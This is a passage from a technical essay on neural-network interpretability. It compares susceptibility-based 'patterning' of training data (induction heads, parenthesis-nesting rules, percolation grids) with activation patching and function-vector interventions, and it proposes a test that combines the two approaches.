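If susceptibilities predict how data affects a component, it should be possible to work backwards from a desired change to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let $\chi$ now be a response matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each possible change in the data. A small change $dh$ in the data then changes the posterior averages of the observables by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, apart from a constant factor. The smallest change in data that comes closest to a target is

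$$dh = \chi^{+}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which works even when $\chi$ has no ordinary inverse. Suppose two kinds of text each affect a different head, with responses of 2 and 0.5. Raising both observables by 0.1 requires weight changes of 0.05 and 0.2. If the weaker response were 0.005, the required change would be 20, far too large for a linear approximation. Weak responses therefore cause the same kind of trouble as flat directions do for the inverse Hessian.

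#### Growing or suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They used the second principal component to identify tokens in repeated pairs, then trained new models with different weights on those tokens' losses, four models for each weight.

With no weight on the strongest induction tokens, almost no induction heads formed. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form earlier and more strongly. Models trained with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, while those trained normally had one or two. Wang and Murfet measured the heads by their attention patterns as well as their susceptibilities, so the result doesn't depend on the susceptibility estimates alone.

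Removing the weight on induction tokens also changed the heads' responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words, so the intervention was not entirely specific. A simpler rule might have produced the same main result. If a model is no longer rewarded for predicting repeated pairs, we would expect it not to learn a circuit for predicting them, however those pairs were identified. None of the four training conditions selects repeated pairs by searching the text directly, a comparison that would show whether susceptibilities improve the selection.

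#### Selecting between two rules

The answer was less obvious in a second experiment, which used small transformers that Li and colleagues (2025) had trained to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data excluded sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. How it classifies the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned.

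Wang and Murfet wanted to influence this choice through the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the posterior assigns more probability to the one with the lower coefficient. If the coefficients differ by 0.5 and there are 10,000 examples, that solution gets roughly $10{,}000^{0.5}=100$ times as much probability. The method assumes that ordinary training is similarly biased towards solutions with lower coefficients.

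Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affects the coefficients of models that had learned either rule. The examples with the largest differences fell into two types, and they generated more of each. They predicted that sequences such as "(())))", which are correctly nested apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end, would raise the coefficient of the nesting rule. They predicted that sequences such as ")))(()", which have nearly equal counts but are mostly out of order, would raise the coefficient of the counting rule. Both rules reject both types, so the additional examples don't directly reveal the intended rule.

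One hundred models were trained on each version of the data. Accuracy on the omitted sequences is close to 1 for a model that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that compares counts.

| Added examples | Predicted shift | Measured change in coefficients | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Towards counting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
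| Almost equal | Towards nesting | Fell for both, mostly for nesting | 0.497 |

The almost-nested examples worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The almost-equal examples were supposed to make the counting rule more complex. They instead made the nesting rule simpler, which also shifted the models in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

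#### A prediction about physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) compared a similar prediction with simpler alternatives. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. They then measured how the loss responded on squares that had to be occupied for such a path to exist. The results suggested that sparser grids would make it easier for the model to learn to form paths.

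Retraining the model with more sparse grids made it learn to form paths faster, and retraining it with more dense grids made it learn more slowly. The susceptibility predicted this more clearly than the loss, the size of the loss gradient, or a dot product of gradients, which came closest. Dot products are much easier to compute, so the extra sampling that the susceptibility requires is worthwhile only if its advantage holds in other settings.

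In another experiment, on colliding particles, the susceptibility of the attention heads changed sign just as the model learned to predict collisions, while that of the whole network stayed flat. Varying only one component's weights can therefore reveal a change that an average over all the weights would hide, but the timing alone doesn't establish which heads calculate the collisions.

#### How much causation this supports

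Retraining provides direct evidence of how data affects a model. In Wang and Murfet's experiments, changing the data made the models develop different heads or learn different rules, and random variation between runs seems unlikely to explain the large effects. The susceptibilities predicted the direction of these changes, but the experiments didn't test whether they predicted the size.

This is weaker evidence for the proposed path from data to behaviour. The almost-equal examples had the intended effect even though the prediction about the coefficients was wrong. The induction experiment would also have to show that a retrained model uses its extra induction heads to predict repeated pairs. A head could have the right attention pattern but contribute little to the output, or another head could provide the same information.

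### Changing activations in a single run

Activation patching tests what a component does in a particular run. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and records the component's activations, the numbers it calculates. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the component's activations with the recorded ones, and let the run continue. If the output changes, the difference between the two sets of activations caused the change.

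In the two-head example, we could patch each head by recording its output on the prompt without the false sentence and inserting that output into the run with the sentence. In network 1, patching head A lowers the probability of "London" from 0.982 to 0.500, while patching head B has no effect. In network 2, patching either head lowers it to 0.881. Patching keeps the weights fixed, whereas a susceptibility depends on how losses vary when the weights change.

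#### How examples combine inside a prompt

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervene on activations to study how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Certain attention heads collect information from the examples, and the sum of their outputs at the last token is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's hidden state on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. For instance, a vector from a prompt that pairs countries with their capitals can make the model respond to a new country with its capital.

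To find each example's contribution, Wang and colleagues blocked attention so that the last token could read only one example and the question. This gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. They then approximated the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum,

$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

with one weight for each position, fitted across many prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, this explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. Adding the reconstructed vector to new prompts restored most of the original vector's effect on accuracy, so the sum preserved information that the model can use.

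Contributions that add up inside the network may not add up in context scores. Suppose two examples each add 2 to the margin $m$ of the correct answer, raising it from 0 to 4. Together they raise the answer's probability from 0.500 to 0.982, but deleting either one lowers it only to 0.881. The two individual deletion effects sum to 0.202, while deleting both examples lowers the probability by 0.482.

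#### How other examples change a contribution

An example's contribution can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this with examples that fit more than one task, such as "Paris → Paris", which fits both copying a word and capitalising it. By contrast, "apple → Apple" fits only capitalising. In their prompts, two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous, and the heads that form the function vector attended more to the unambiguous ones.

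In an attention head, the queries and keys determine how much attention each earlier token gets, and the values hold the information it supplies. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear examples in other prompts, the preference disappeared, and attention again depended mainly on position. This shows that the keys are a cause of the preference. Deleting a whole example could not have shown this, because it removes the keys and values together.

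The preference became stronger when examples could exchange information, which Wang and colleagues tested by comparing the normal model with a version in which they blocked attention between examples. Letting the examples interact made attention more concentrated in ambiguous prompts, but in ordinary ten-example prompts it mainly moved attention from later to earlier examples. The same heads therefore weighted an example differently depending on what surrounded it.

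They then swapped the queries and keys separately from the values, which produced four combinations of normal and blocked activations. The queries and keys improved the function vector most consistently, especially in ambiguous prompts, while the effect of the values varied more. Earlier examples therefore help mainly by changing which examples the model attends to, and less reliably by changing the information it takes from them. Neither an influence score nor a context score could separate these effects.

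These interventions have their own limitations. Blocking attention between examples may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Wang and colleagues tried adding the vector at a range of layers and strengths, and report the best accuracy. Their result shows that the vector can make the model perform the task, but the model may use it less effectively when it runs normally. In ablation studies, later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a small effect doesn't prove that the component was unimportant.

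### Testing the two approaches on the same behaviour

The susceptibility studies described here don't directly compare susceptibilities with activation patching. The closest they come is Baker and colleagues' test against zero ablation. Kreer and colleagues' retraining tests of the Bayesian influence function don't identify the heads involved.

The induction circuit would be a good place to start, because its heads are known and the model is small enough to sample each head many times:

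1. Collect passages in which a pair of tokens repeats. For each one, make a second version with a different pair in the first position, so that the later pair is no longer a repetition.
2. Run the model on both versions. Patch each head's output from the altered passage into the original run, and measure the fall in the log-probability of the repeated token.
3. Estimate each head's susceptibility to the same token in the same context, using only the covariance over that head's weights.
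4. Compare the rankings of the 16 heads for each token. Estimate the susceptibilities twice from separate chains, to find out how much agreement the sampling noise allows.
5. Repeat the test on common phrases, for which the multigram heads should matter more, and patch pairs of heads in case one compensates for another.

If the two rankings agreed on both kinds of text, a susceptibility could be evidence of what a head does in a given prompt. If the susceptibilities were consistent between chains but didn't match the patching effects, we would have to read them as measures of how the head responds to changes in training, as in the case where $m=a+b$.

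A similar test could be applied to the pairs of words that the Bayesian influence function links. If the losses on "She" and "elle" vary together because both predictions use the same heads, then patching the heads that matter most for "She" should change the prediction of "elle" more than patching other heads that affect the average loss equally. Since the two words usually appear in different passages, each patch would need its own altered prompt.

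Patching could also complete Wang and Murfet's experiment. In each of their 16 models, one could patch the induction heads and measure how much worse the model predicts repeated pairs. If the effect grew with the weight given to induction tokens in training, retraining would link the data to the heads, and patching would link the heads to the output.
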